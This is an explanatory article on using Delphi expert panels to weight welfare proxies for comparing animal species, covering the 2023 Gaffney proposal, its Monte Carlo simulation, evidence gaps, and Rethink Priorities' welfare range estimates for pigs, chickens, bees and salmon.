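# Using the Delphi method to weight welfare proxies by the strength of their evidence

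## What welfare proxies are and how a Delphi panel works

Welfare proxies are observable traits of animals, such as the number of neurons in the brain or a particular behavior, that researchers take as evidence about experiences they cannot observe. The Delphi method pools expert judgments through repeated anonymous questionnaires. Charities with a limited budget for farm animals want to compare the harm that practices do to different species, for instance whether tail docking is worse for a pig than beak trimming is for a hen. Any answer rests on several proxies, some of them much better evidence than others, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give each one. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* (2023), a methods paper in animal welfare science, proposes using a Delphi panel to set these weights.

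### Why comparing a pig with a hen takes proxies

Tail docking in piglets and beak trimming in hens look much alike. Most intensive pig farms dock piglets' tails in the first week of life, without anaesthetic, using heated clippers that cut and cauterize at once. Most intensive egg farms remove roughly a third of a young hen's upper beak with a hot blade that does the same. Both procedures cause acute pain that disrupts normal behaviour for a while, and both can leave neuromas, nerve tumours that stay sensitive permanently. Farms also justify them in similar ways: piglets bite long tails, and hens with whole beaks injure and sometimes kill each other. Knowing these facts from the veterinary literature isn't enough to judge which animal is worse off.

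Some comparisons between species are easy. A sow in a crate who cannot reach her piglets is probably having a bad time, and a healthy hen pecking at corn is probably having a good one, so the hen is faring better. The comparison is harder when both animals are faring well or both are faring badly. For example, a pig whose tail was recently docked is in pain, and a hen who has not eaten for eight hours is hungry. Most people would guess that the pig is worse off, but they may only be imagining how the pain and hunger would feel to a human.

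A researcher can record how long a piglet guards its wound, or how much of the stress hormone cortisol it produces, and compare the result with those of other piglets. The same can be done with hens. These measurements can show that an animal is doing badly for its species. To compare a piglet with a hen, one also needs to know how bad things can get for each species.

An animal's welfare is how well or badly it is faring. According to hedonism, welfare depends only on how good or bad experiences feel, so an animal has welfare only if it is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that feel good or bad. In other theories, welfare can depend on bodily health, natural behaviour or whether animals get what they want. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* assumes hedonism for simplicity, while allowing that researchers could start from a different theory.

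An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare it can have at a given time. A contented pig and a pig in agony differ in welfare but may have the same range. If hens had half the range of pigs, a harm that lowered each animal's welfare by a tenth of its range would lower the pig's welfare by twice as much as the hen's. Range also differs from sensitivity, since one animal may flinch at a lighter touch than another but be unable to feel anything as bad.

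No instrument measures a welfare range, so researchers use proxies. A proxy is an observable trait that serves as evidence of something about welfare that nobody can observe directly. In welfare assessment, an indicator is a measure of how an animal is faring now. For example, the hours a piglet spends guarding its wound are an indicator of its pain today. Pigs' ability to work out what another pig knows about the location of food is a candidate proxy, because it may bear on how well or badly pigs could fare, and a pig has this ability however it is faring now. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* uses the two words interchangeably. If a panel did the same, some members could easily end up thinking about pigs' present condition while others thought about their capacities.

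### Strong proxies, weak proxies and what a weight does

Neuron counts alone look like weak evidence about welfare because it is unclear how they relate to feeling. Two brains with the same number of neurons may differ in where those neurons are and how they connect. Many of the neurons may also serve functions, such as coordinating movement, that have little to do with how good or bad anything feels. Counts are still an attractive proxy because they are relatively easy to compare across species, and figures already exist for many of the animals in question.

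Nociceptors, the nerve endings that respond to damage, are more obviously connected to pain. But having them does not prove that an animal feels pain, because the human nervous system can register damage (nociception) without the person experiencing anything.

Judgment bias seems to be a stronger proxy than a cell count because it is much closer to feeling. In a typical test, an experimenter teaches an animal that one tone brings food and another brings something unpleasant, then plays a tone halfway between them. If animals from bad conditions respond to the ambiguous tone as though the unpleasant thing were coming, while animals from good conditions approach as though for food, something like a mood seems to be affecting their decisions. This is better evidence that the animals have moods than of how intense those moods can get. Because a welfare range depends on intensity, a trait can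 be an excellent proxy for sentience but a mediocre one for range.

A proxy weight sets how much a proxy counts in the overall estimate. Suppose that pigs and hens both show judgment bias, so each scores 1 on that proxy, and that pigs score 1 on neuron count while hens score 0.2 (an invented figure). If judgment bias gets 90 points out of 100 and neuron count gets 10, the hen's weighted average is 0.92 of the pig's. Swapping the weights lowers it to 0.28, even though the facts about the animals are the same. The first set of weights gives hens and pigs nearly equal welfare ranges, while the second would give a charity some reason to put pigs first.

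No experiment can measure a proxy weight, so people have to judge it. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) divided the material that goes into decisions by how much evidence supports it. He put knowledge at one end and speculation at the other, and called the large area between them "opinion", where there is some basis for belief but not enough to settle the question. Proxy weights are at best opinion in this sense. Someone who has spent years studying pain in fish may have good reasons to think that nociceptors are more informative than neuron counts, but cannot show that they deserve three times the weight.

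### How a Delphi panel runs

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s in a study for the US Air Force. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the aim as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. Their own experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The method became known outside defence after 1964, when RAND published a long-range forecast of science and technology that used it.

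One person or team, the facilitator, writes the questionnaires, collects the answers and returns the summaries. The experts do not meet.

The facilitator first has to choose the panel. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend between 5 and 20 people with different kinds of knowledge, though they say there is no firm rule. Deciding who counts as an expert is harder. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, mentions standing among peers, years of experience, access to relevant information and experts' assessments of their own competence, but these criteria may pick out different people. For welfare proxies, a facilitator would presumably want neuroscientists, people who study behaviour, and perhaps someone who has thought about how either kind of finding relates to feeling.

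The facilitator then sends out the first questionnaire. In a classical Delphi, this questionnaire is open-ended. The experts list the issues that matter, and the facilitator merges their lists into one structured questionnaire for the next round. Most facilitators now skip this step and write the questions themselves, which is simpler but limits the panel to weighing the proxies that the facilitator thought of. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, include this kind of restriction among the common reasons a Delphi fails, because organisers who specify the structure too tightly leave the panel no room to bring in another view of the problem.

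Brown follows a single question, the size of the world's population in the year 2000, through four questionnaires. In the first, each expert gives an estimate and rates their own competence from 1 to 4. The facilitator works out the median, or middle estimate, and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the estimates, and sends these figures back to the experts without names. In the second questionnaire, the experts may revise their estimates and give their reasons. Those with low estimates point to birth control, growing prosperity and deaths from war and disease, while those with high estimates point to medical advances and better agriculture. The facilitator summarises the reasons, and in the third round the experts criticise those they find unconvincing. In the fourth, they see the criticisms and an updated median and interquartile range, then give a final estimate.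 The median of the final estimates is the group's answer.

A panel could discuss a question about proxies in the same way. One expert might argue for giving judgment bias a lot of weight because few other tests show a mood changing a decision. Another might reply that ordinary learning explains some of the results, with no mood involved. Each would read the other's argument without knowing who wrote it.

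Delphi panels differ in which experts are asked to explain their answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a procedure in which the facilitator invites only those whose answers fall outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider them. Rowe and Wright prefer to ask everyone for reasons, because people who give similar figures may have quite different reasons. Asking everyone seems right for proxy weights. Two experts might both give neuron counts 20 points, one because she thinks large brains allow more intense feeling and the other because he doesn't know what weight to give and wants to hedge.

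Rowe and Wright use stability as the criterion for ending the rounds. The facilitator stops when the answers have more or less stopped changing, and three structured rounds are generally enough. *The Delphi method*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, gives a slightly different criterion, a "satisfactory level of consensus", meaning that the answers vary less than they did and little enough for the purpose. Many studies set a threshold for consensus, which might be that 80 per cent of the answers lie within 10 points of the median.

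A panel's answers can be stable without its members agreeing, for example when half of them say 10, the other half say 70, and everyone repeats their answer in the next round. Rowe and Wright think it would be a mistake to run more rounds to try to force agreement if the panel members have real grounds for their positions. Experts also tend to drop out as the rounds go on, which is a practical reason to stop.

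After the last round, the facilitator combines the experts' answers, usually weighting them equally. The result may be the mean, the median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme answers.

### What the four features are for

Rowe and Wright name four necessary features of the method: anonymity, repetition, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers. Each addresses a problem that arises in meetings. Dalkey lists three features because he combines repetition and feedback.

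Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people. According to Dalkey, a discussion group's opinion depends heavily on whoever talks the most, and how much people talk has very little correlation with how much they know. Rowe and Wright add that the majority view and the status of the person making a suggestion can also sway a group. With anonymity, a junior researcher who thinks the field's favourite proxy is worthless can write this down without having to say it in front of the professor who made the proxy popular.

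Repeating the questions gives the experts a chance to change their minds. People dislike abandoning a position they have taken in public, but the panel's answers are anonymous, so an expert can move from 70 to 40 without losing face. Another round also gives everyone time to consider points they had missed or dismissed too quickly.

The facilitator uses controlled feedback to try to keep out what Dalkey calls noise, the large part of any discussion that concerns the interests of the group or its members and has little to do with the problem. The feedback also covers all the panellists, including those who would have stayed silent in a meeting. However, a lot depends on the facilitator, because an expert's argument reaches the rest of the panel only in the facilitator's wording. Linstone and Turoff list poor summaries among the reasons Delphi studies fail.

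A Delphi panel can finish with its members still far apart, because the facilitator computes the group's answer statistically from their individual answers. In a committee that must produce one figure, the last person holding out comes under pressure to give in. Dalkey thought another benefit of the statistical summary was probably more important, which is that every member's opinion counts towards the result. With a median, each opinion counts only in a limited way, because the expert with the highest answer could raise it from 70 to 100 without changing the median.

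These features may not remove social pressure altogether. An expert who answered 70 and sees that the median is 25 knows his answer is far from most of the others, even if nobody else knows it is his. Rowe and Wright suspect that feedback consisting only of averages may encourage the kind of group pressure the method is meant to avoid.

### Panels that look for disagreement

A conventional Delphi panel looks for consensus, or at least welcomes it. Murray Turoff introduced a different kind, the policy Delphi, in 1969. His chapter in Linstone and Turoff describes its purpose as generating "the strongest possible opposing views" on how to resolve a policy issue. He thought there are no experts on such an issue, only informed advocates and referees. The decision-maker wants to see all the options, with the evidence for each, rather than have a panel make the decision. Turoff reports that some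 sponsors ask for a design that hinders consensus.

Which kind of Delphi suits proxy weights depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose one expert gives nociceptors a low weight because she hasn't come across a relevant study. If another panellist mentions the study and she raises her weight, the panel has gained something by moving closer together. But if she gives them a low weight because she thinks conscious pain requires a cortex, and a colleague disagrees, another questionnaire is unlikely to settle the matter. Averaging their weights would produce a compromise between theories of consciousness that both experts may have no reason to accept. A policy Delphi would report both positions and the weights that go with them.

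A facilitator who wants consensus can also get it by ignoring disagreements. Linstone and Turoff warn that dissenters then become discouraged and drop out, so the agreement among those who remain is artificial.

### Five experts and one proxy

In a hypothetical panel, five experts each say how many points out of 100 a proxy should get. They then see an anonymous summary of the answers and answer again.

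| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10, 20, 25, 30, 70 | 15, 20, 25, 30, 40 |
| Median | 25 | 25 |
| Mean | 31 | 26 |
| Distance from lowest to highest | 60 | 25 |
| Interquartile range | 20 to 30 | 20 to 30 |

(With only five answers, the table takes the second and the fourth as the quartiles.)

Three of the experts have not changed their weights. The lowest weight has risen by 5 points and the highest has fallen by 30, which lowers the mean from 31 to 26 but leaves the median at 25. So the proxy's weight falls by 5 points if the facilitator reports means, and stays the same if the facilitator reports medians.

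The answers show convergence, a narrowing of the spread from one round to the next, when the spread is measured as the distance between the lowest and highest answers. The interquartile range has not changed. Whether the panel agrees depends on the consensus threshold. If 80 per cent of the answers must lie within 10 points of the median, the panel fails in the first round, with three answers out of five, and passes in the second, with four. If the interquartile range must be no wider than 10 points, the panel already passes in the first round, before anyone has seen a summary. This is a good reason to choose the threshold before looking at the answers.

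The second set of answers may be more or less accurate than the first. If the proxy deserves 25 points, the two experts who moved have both improved. If it deserves 70, one expert was right at the start and then moved away from the right answer, and the mean is now further from the truth. The table would look the same in either case, and it would look the same whether he moved because someone sent in a good argument or because he disliked being so far from everyone else. The reasons the experts write down may give some clue.

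Dalkey himself noted that convergence is undesirable if it takes the panel away from the correct answer. Brown describes a small 1964 RAND test in which a group given feedback reached a sharper consensus than a control group without it, but was no more accurate. The experimenters could measure accuracy only because they had chosen questions whose answers could be looked up in an almanac. A facilitator asking about proxy weights cannot check the panel's answers this way.

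## The 2023 proposal to weight proxies with a Delphi panel

The case for weighting proxies came before the proposal to have a Delphi panel do it. Jason Schukraft of Rethink Priorities, a think tank that studies how to do the most good with limited resources, made it in *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status* (2020). He wanted to help animal charities choose between species, and he focused on capacity for welfare and moral status. Capacity for welfare is how good or bad an animal's life can go, which is close to a welfare range but covers a life instead of a moment. Moral status is how much the animal's experiences matter morally.

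### Schukraft's case for unequal weights

One way to compare animals is to ask experts directly in a questionnaire, for example, how many minutes of suffering a lobster should endure to spare a frog a hundred minutes. The experts weigh all the considerations however they think best. Schukraft calls this the holistic approach. It is quick, and he thinks most organisations have no realistic alternative in the short term. He also doubts that a simple quantitative model would do better than the overall judgment of someone who knows the field.

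He worries that nobody, including the expert, can see what produced the judgment. People tend to prefer fur to scales, four legs to eight, and big eyes to small ones. An expert may share these preferences without noticing, since there is no independent measurement to check the judgment against. Surveys of the public give some idea of how much such answers can vary. In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander asked 50 people how many animals of various species equalled one human in value, and the median answer for chickens was 500. When one of his commenters repeated the survey with 263 people, the median was 25.

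The alternative, which Schukraft calls atomistic, is to break the question into parts. Researchers list the features that could affect how well or badly an animal's life goes, such as self-awareness or the intensity of its pains. They find measurable proxies for these features, give the proxies weights, and search the scientific literature to see how each animal scores. Schukraft imagined a table of about 30 features for about 30 orders of animals (broad groups such as the primates) and expected the work to take 5,000 to 7,000 hours. The result would still depend on judgment, but other people could see the judgments and dispute them. Two researchers who disagree about hens could find out whether they differ over how much self-awareness matters or over how much of it hens have.

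Schukraft argues against giving every feature the same weight, although that would be simplest. Under hedonism, sociability, self-awareness and long-term planning might all affect the pleasures and pains an animal can have, but such different traits are unlikely to affect them equally. Researchers who are unsure which theory of welfare is right also have reason to give more weight to features that matter on many theories. For example, nearly every theory counts pain as bad for an animal, but fewer treat self-control as relevant to its welfare. Equal weights would also count some characteristics more than once, because researchers may use several proxies for one characteristic and only one for another.

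Choosing the weights is much harder than showing that they should differ. Schukraft quotes the philosopher Jean Kazez on ranking bower birds, crows and wolves. The bower bird comes first if artistic ability matters most, the crow if intelligence does, and the wolf if sociability does, but we have no definite idea how much each of these matters. The right weight for one feature may also depend on whether the animal has another.

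Schukraft concludes that accurate single figures are probably out of reach, and that the honest approach is to give each feature a range of weights. These ranges may be too wide to guide decisions. Suppose judgment bias could deserve anywhere from 10 to 90 points out of 100, with the rest going to neuron count. The hen's welfare range in the earlier two-proxy example would then be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.92 of the pig's, and a charity choosing between hens and pigs would know little more than before. Schukraft thinks a project with this result would be "almost useless".

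His essay contains no procedure for narrowing the ranges. In a footnote, he quotes a paper on ecological models that mentions the Delphi method as a way of building consensus among experts.

### From a theory of welfare to a table of evidence

*A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons*, which Gaffney and colleagues published in January 2023, suggests using the Delphi method to set the weights. Schukraft helped conceive the proposal, which has much in common with his atomistic approach. The proposal has four tasks: choosing a theory of welfare, choosing and weighting proxies, reviewing the evidence for each species, and running a simulation that turns the weights and the evidence into an estimate.

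The theory of welfare comes first because it determines what the proxies should be evidence of. If welfare consists in bodily health, the proxies should be signs of a healthy body, and judgment bias may be irrelevant. Under hedonism, they should be evidence of how good or bad experiences can feel. Fixing the theory also makes the weights simpler to interpret than Schukraft's, which depend on how much a feature matters to welfare, how plausible the relevant theories are, and how many proxies stand for the same feature. A panel that assumes hedonism can focus on how good each proxy is as evidence.

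The next task is to choose and weight the proxies. Researchers should be able to measure a proxy and compare it across species, and it should suit the way each animal lives. Emotional contagion, in which one animal comes to share another's emotional state, might be a reasonable proxy for animals that live in groups. It would be unfair to octopuses, which are mostly solitary, because a low score would not show that they feel less. Gaffney and colleagues suggest that comparing whole families or classes would partly solve this problem, since the class that contains octopuses also contains squid that live in schools.

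Gaffney and colleagues describe the Delphi panel in a few sentences. They ask for at least two rounds, but do not specify how large the panel should be, which disciplines it should include, what scale the experts should use or when the rounds should end. The facilitator would have to decide these details, and the wording of the question could also change the weights. For example, experts might give judgment bias a high weight if asked about evidence of sentience, but a much lower one if asked about welfare range.

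Researchers then search the literature on each species. For each paper, they record the findings about the proxy and how credible the paper is. They might rate the evidence on a verbal scale from "lean no" to "yes", or count how many criteria the animal meets. For instance, a 2021 review of sentience in octopuses, crabs and related animals used eight criteria, and classed the evidence as extremely strong if an animal met seven or eight of them and as unknown or unlikely if it met one or none.

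Rating credibility also takes judgment. Some research on animal cognition relies on small samples and noisy measurements, and journals seem to prefer surprising results, so the literature may exaggerate what animals can do. But people may also doubt findings about some species more readily than others. In the mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, and the animal passes if it tries to remove the mark. When a small fish, the cleaner wrasse, passed in 2019, critics questioned the controls and whether a fish scraping its body is comparable to an ape touching its face. Gaffney and colleagues take the reaction as a hint that people are more sceptical of such claims about animals they regard as lower. If the people rating the papers share this attitude, fish could get lower scores whatever weights the panel chooses.

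The scores also need a common scale. Gaffney and colleagues imagine an index species that has the highest value observed for every proxy, and express each real animal's value as a fraction of it. This fraction is straightforward to calculate for a count, but less so for a trait that reviewers have rated in words. If the rating for judgment bias in crayfish is "lean yes", somebody has to turn that phrase into a number, and the paper gives no rule for doing so. A score of 0.6 might mean that crayfish have a 60 per cent chance of having the trait, or that they have 60 per cent as much of it as the index species.

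Researchers must choose a scale even for traits they can count. A commenter on Schukraft's essay asked whether a trait like neuron count should be averaged as it is or transformed first. An animal with 200 million neurons scores 0.1 relative to one with 2 billion if researchers use raw counts, and about 0.89 if they use logarithms. The choice of scale might make more difference than whether neuron count gets 10 points or 20, which a panel could spend several rounds deciding.

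### How the simulation uses the panel's weights

The last task is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the uncertain inputs at random many times and collects the results. In the version that Gaffney and colleagues propose, each run has three steps:

1. Choose one member of the Delphi panel at random and give each proxy the weight that this person gave it.
2. Choose one paper at random for each proxy, with more credible papers more likely to come up, and draw a value for the proxy from that paper's results.
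3. Use the panellist's weights to calculate the weighted average of these values.

A computer repeats the steps at least 10,000 times and plots the results as a histogram. Each result is an estimate of the species' welfare range as a fraction of the index species'. Researchers can take the mean of these estimates, or an interval that contains most of them.

An invented example shows what happens to the panel's answers. Three panellists have finished their last round, and each has divided 100 points between three proxies from the paper: judgment bias, social learning (learning from other animals) and boredom-like behaviour. To begin with, suppose that there is only one paper on each proxy and that pigs score 0.8 on judgment bias, 0.6 on social learning and 0.4 on boredom-like behaviour.

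| | Judgment bias | Social learning | Boredom-like behaviour | Pigs' weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.66 |
| Panellist B | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0.58 |
| Panellist C | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.68 |

For panellist A, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.66. Over 10,000 runs, each panellist is selected about 3,333 times, so the histogram has three bars of roughly equal height at 0.58, 0.66 and 0.68.

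In a conventional Delphi, the facilitator would combine the weights first and then score the pig once. The median weights here are 50, 30 and 20, the same as panellist A's, and they give a score of 0.66. A reader couldn't tell from that score that one expert in three thought boredom-like behaviour was the best evidence. The mean weights give 0.64, which is also the mean of the three bars, so drawing panellists at random doesn't change the average result in this example. It also shows the spread of scores, so a charity can see that the experts' remaining disagreement moves the pig's score by a tenth of the index species' range and decide whether that is enough to matter.

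This also makes it less important for the panel to agree. If panellist B has good reasons for her weights, she can keep them without spoiling the result. However, the simulation preserves only the disagreement left after the last round. If panellist C started at 80 points for judgment bias and came down to 60 because he felt uncomfortable differing from the others, the histogram is narrower than it should be, and readers can't tell this from it. Running the simulation again with the first-round weights and publishing both histograms would take very little work.

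Differences between papers add to the disagreement. Suppose there are two papers on judgment bias in pigs. One gives a score of 0.9 and is credible enough to be used in three out of four runs, while the other gives 0.5. The average is still 0.8, but there are now six possible results.

| | With the 0.9 paper | With the 0.5 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Panellist B | 0.61 | 0.49 |
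| Panellist C | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The results run from 0.49 to 0.74, and about four fifths of their variance comes from the conflict between the two papers. Another round of questionnaires would do little to narrow this histogram, even if the panellists came to agree completely, but another study of judgment bias in pigs might narrow it a lot. Gaffney and colleagues hope that their method will help to show which research is most worth doing, but a single histogram doesn't separate disagreement among panellists from conflict between papers. To separate them, the researchers would have to vary the panellists while holding the papers fixed, then do the reverse.

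The published steps score one species and don't specify whether a comparison of two should use the same panellist for both in each run. Suppose hens score 0.7 on judgment bias and match pigs on the other two proxies. Their averages are 0.61 with panellist A's weights, 0.55 with B's and 0.62 with C's, so all three panellists put pigs ahead. But if the computer draws a panellist for the pig and then draws again for the hen, it will sometimes compare the pig's score with B's weights, 0.58, to the hen's score with A's or C's. Hens then come out ahead in two runs out of nine. Using one panellist for both animals in each run avoids the problem.

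Gaffney and colleagues call the histogram the probability distribution of the species' welfare range. That is correct only if each panellist is equally likely to be right and the panel's answers include the right weights. Running the simulation a million times would make the bars more exact, but they would still reflect only three opinions. The histogram can also leave out the panellists' own uncertainty. An expert who thinks judgment bias deserves between 20 and 80 points may write down 50, and so may an expert who is sure of 50. Schukraft's suggestion of giving each feature a range of weights would fit easily into the simulation, since the computer could draw a weight from the chosen panellist's range.

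### Gaps in the evidence

The proposal assumes that somebody has studied the animals. Gaffney and colleagues' example table covers pigs, chickens, salmon, crayfish and bees, and 4 of its 15 entries are "unknown". Two of these are the salmon entries for judgment bias and boredom-like behaviour. The salmon entry for social learning cites a study of wild common carp rather than salmon.

Suppose salmon score 0.6 on social learning, the same as pigs. Gaffney and colleagues discuss two ways to handle other proxies whose values are unknown. Researchers can leave those proxies out and shift their weight to the known proxies, or copy the missing values from the other species in the comparison.

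| | Pigs | Salmon, unknowns left out | Salmon, unknowns copied from pigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Panellist B | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Panellist C | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

If researchers leave out the unknowns, social learning receives all the weight for salmon. Salmon then score 0.60 whether panellists gave social learning 1 point or 30.

With panellist B's weights, this puts salmon ahead of pigs. She thinks boredom-like behaviour is the strongest evidence, and pigs do badly on it, while salmon avoid a low score because nobody has tested them for it. The histogram would also be misleading if the 0.6 comes from a single paper with a single value. All the salmon results would then fall in one bar while the pig results were spread out, so the salmon welfare range would look the most precisely known even though we know least about salmon.

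A partial gap distorts the weights less obviously. In the paper's table, bees have entries for judgment bias and social learning but not for boredom-like behaviour. Panellist B gave these proxies 30, 30 and 40 points respectively. Once the 40 points drop out, her weights for bees become 50 and 50, which she never chose.

Copying the missing values from pigs produces the opposite result. Salmon now have the pig's 0.8 on judgment bias and 0.4 on boredom-like behaviour, along with their own 0.6 on social learning, so they match the pig exactly, whatever weights the panel chooses. If salmon scored only 0.3 on social learning, they would fall behind by at most 0.09 with A's or B's weights and 0.06 with C's. Gaffney and colleagues accept this. Copying values reflects a judgment that it is better to err towards treating species as equal, and they think the comparisons that still show a difference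 may be numerous enough to be useful. They reject copying from the index species because salmon would then get the highest value found in any animal for every trait that nobody had looked for in salmon.

Gaps in the evidence can therefore leave the weights with no effect, and these gaps seem likely to occur where the weights would matter most. *The Welfare Range Table* (2022), a literature review covering more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species, found that information generally becomes scarcer as one moves from land vertebrates to invertebrates. Many of the least-known traits were affective, meaning they concern feelings and moods. A panel that assumes hedonism would presumably give affective traits some of its highest weights, but for many animals there would be no data to apply those weights to.

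Researchers could fill some gaps with evidence from related species, as the salmon entry already does with carp. Schukraft wanted to compare whole orders partly because most individual species have had too little research to fill a table. But an order can be very diverse. Humans and lemurs are both primates, and neuron counts differ by a factor of 24 among the Carnivora, the order that includes cats, dogs and bears. Carp and salmon belong to different orders, so even comparing whole orders would not justify using carp evidence for salmon.

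It would help to publish each species' score with the share of the panel's weight that rests on data about that species. In this example, that share would be 100 points out of 100 for pigs. For salmon it would be 30 with A's or B's weights and 20 with C's, or zero if the carp study doesn't count. Readers could then see that the salmon score depends very little on the panel.

### Intensity, human standards and politics

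Gaffney and colleagues discuss several other difficulties, including that the intensity of an animal's experiences is very hard to measure. Animals generally move faster towards rewards they want more, but speed is an imperfect proxy for the strength of a desire because some individuals work harder than others for the same reward. Between species, speed also depends on whether the animal swims, walks or flies, and whether it is a predator or prey. Comparing each animal's speed with its own baseline removes some of these differences.

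Gaffney and colleagues suggest that experts can give a poor proxy for intensity a very low weight, so that mistakes about it barely affect the result. This works when the panel has better proxies for intensity to rely on. If all the proxies for intensity are poor, giving them low weights makes the result depend mostly on traits like social learning, which researchers may be able to measure more reliably but which may be weak evidence of intensity.

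The weights also cannot show that the evidence as a whole is weak. A weighted average depends only on the ratios between the weights, so weights of 50, 30 and 20 give the same result as weights of 5, 3 and 2. An expert can use a low weight to mark one proxy as bad evidence, but has no way to record that all of them are. A facilitator would have to ask a separate question, perhaps how much the experts would trust an estimate based on the whole list.

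The choice of proxies also reflects a human point of view. Researchers look for traits that seem to matter to human welfare, and they validate many welfare indicators by testing them on people. They may overlook whole categories of evidence that would reveal differences between other species, so Gaffney and colleagues warn against concluding that two species have the same welfare range just because the method finds no difference. If sentience evolved separately in different groups of animals, there may be no proxies that work for all of them. More Delphi rounds won't correct a bias that every panellist shares. An open-ended first round might help a little, since a specialist in bees may think of a proxy that people who study pigs would not.

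Anyone who rejects hedonism, or wants to combine it with other theories, has more work to do. If welfare consists of bodily health, natural behaviour and experience, each component would need a separate Delphi exercise, possibly with different experts. Vets might weight the proxies for health, for instance, while people who study wild animals weight those for natural behaviour. Gaffney and colleagues recommend concentrating research on proxies that turn out to matter for every component. But to get one overall welfare range, somebody has to decide how much health counts compared with experience. Expertise in veterinary medicine or animal behaviour isn't enough to decide this, because it is a question about what is good for an animal.

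Finally, Gaffney and colleagues expect that experts will find it hard to agree on the proxies and their weights, and that the results may add new tensions to disputes that are already political, such as the one over whether fish feel pain. They don't regard this as a reason to avoid the method, but ask users of the results to consider how different groups will receive them. Publishing every panellist's final weights anonymously would probably help, because a fish farmer or campaigner who dislikes the overall estimate could see how it changes under the weights they find most reasonable.

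### The proposal since 2023

No one appears to have published a panel study that follows this plan. Gaffney and colleagues described it as a substantial research programme that would take a long time and need people from many disciplines. Rethink Priorities has published figures in *Welfare range estimates*, but set the weights without a panel.

Rethink Priorities' *Valuing Impacts Across Species* (2024), an agenda for future research, still lists expert surveys among the projects the organisation would like to pursue. One option is to ask researchers in comparative cognition and consciousness science about separate factors, such as how much the possible intensity of pain varies, and then combine their answers with moral assumptions to compare species. A Delphi panel on proxy weights would work similarly, although the agenda does not mention repeated rounds.

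Since then, Delphi panels on animal welfare have addressed other questions. In *Selection of Animal Welfare Indicators for Primates in Rescue Centres* (2025), for example, 23 experts completed two rounds on which indicators to use for one species of capuchin monkey.

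## Rethink Priorities' estimates: weights set without a panel

Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which began in May 2021, estimated the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species from a long list of proxies. The team weighted the proxies mostly by a single ratio, which it chose itself. The proxies it was most confident about counted five times as much as the rest. The team published enough of its workings for others to see roughly how much this ratio affects the estimates.

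### From 90 traits to a score

The team, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, also included comparative psychologists, entomologists, fish welfare researchers and a vet. They started from three theories about what good and bad feelings do for an animal. Feelings may signal what is good or bad for it, let it compare unlike options on one scale, or help it learn. Any trait that might be relevant to one of these functions was a candidate, and the final list had more than 90. One was reversal learning, the ability to stop making a response that no longer brings a reward and switch to another.

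For each trait in each species, reviewers searched the scientific literature and recorded one of five judgments of how likely the species is to have the trait. These don't measure how much of the trait the species has. A simulation then turned the judgments into probabilities, as Duffy explains in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the project's technical document.

| Judgment | Probability that the animal has the trait | Average score |
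|---|---|---|
| Likely yes | 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 |
| Lean yes | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Lean no | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Likely no | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

In each run, the computer picks a probability at random from the band and uses it to simulate whether the animal has the trait. If pigs are rated "likely yes" and the computer draws 0.8, they have an 80 per cent chance of scoring 1 and otherwise score 0. The computer does this 10,000 times for every trait.

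Because "unknown" scores zero, evidence that a species lacks a trait can, oddly, raise its score. Salmon score zero for a trait that nobody has looked for in salmon. If a study then suggests that salmon probably lack it, the judgment becomes "likely no" and their average score rises to 0.125.

The computer adds up the animal's scores, counting each high-confidence trait five times, and does the same for a human, whom the team assumed to have every trait. The models use these scores differently. The simplest divide the animal's total by the human's, which gives the animal's weighted share of the traits. One model cubes both totals first. Another divides the animal's total for feeling-related traits by its total for cognitive traits, based on the idea that animals less able to reason about their feelings have them undiluted.

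The team adjusted each model's results in two ways. Some animals see a flashing light as flashing at rates where humans see a steady glow, which may indicate that they experience more per second. The team gave this a 28 per cent chance of mattering for welfare and scaled the ranges accordingly. It then multiplied each range by the probability that the animal is sentient. Finally, it combined nine models, including one based only on neuron counts, and treated each as equally likely to be correct.

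### The published figures

Rethink Priorities published the results in January 2023 as fractions of the human welfare range.

| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |

Going by the medians, a hen has about 64 per cent of a pig's range. But the intervals are so wide that they hardly rule anything out, and the lower ends for pigs and chickens come from a single model. Pigs have about half a per cent as many neurons as humans, so the neuron model gives them 0.005. Since that model supplies one draw in nine, it fills the whole bottom 5 per cent of the results. Without it, Duffy gets a lower end of 0.199 for pigs, nearly forty times as high, while the median only rises from 0.512 to 0.565. (Her medians differ slightly from the published ones.)

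Bees score higher than salmon, which the team found implausible. It kept the result, partly because it was worried about a bias towards vertebrates and partly because it saw no non-arbitrary way to adjust the scores. The proxies may contribute little to this result. The median probability of sentience was 0.422 for bees and 0.327 for salmon. Dividing each published median by these figures, which crudely undoes the adjustment for sentience, gives about 0.17 for both animals. Salmon had a low probability because the team started from 2019 estimates that did not cover them, so it used the figures for crabs. The evidence about salmon then raised the median only from 0.311 to 0.327.

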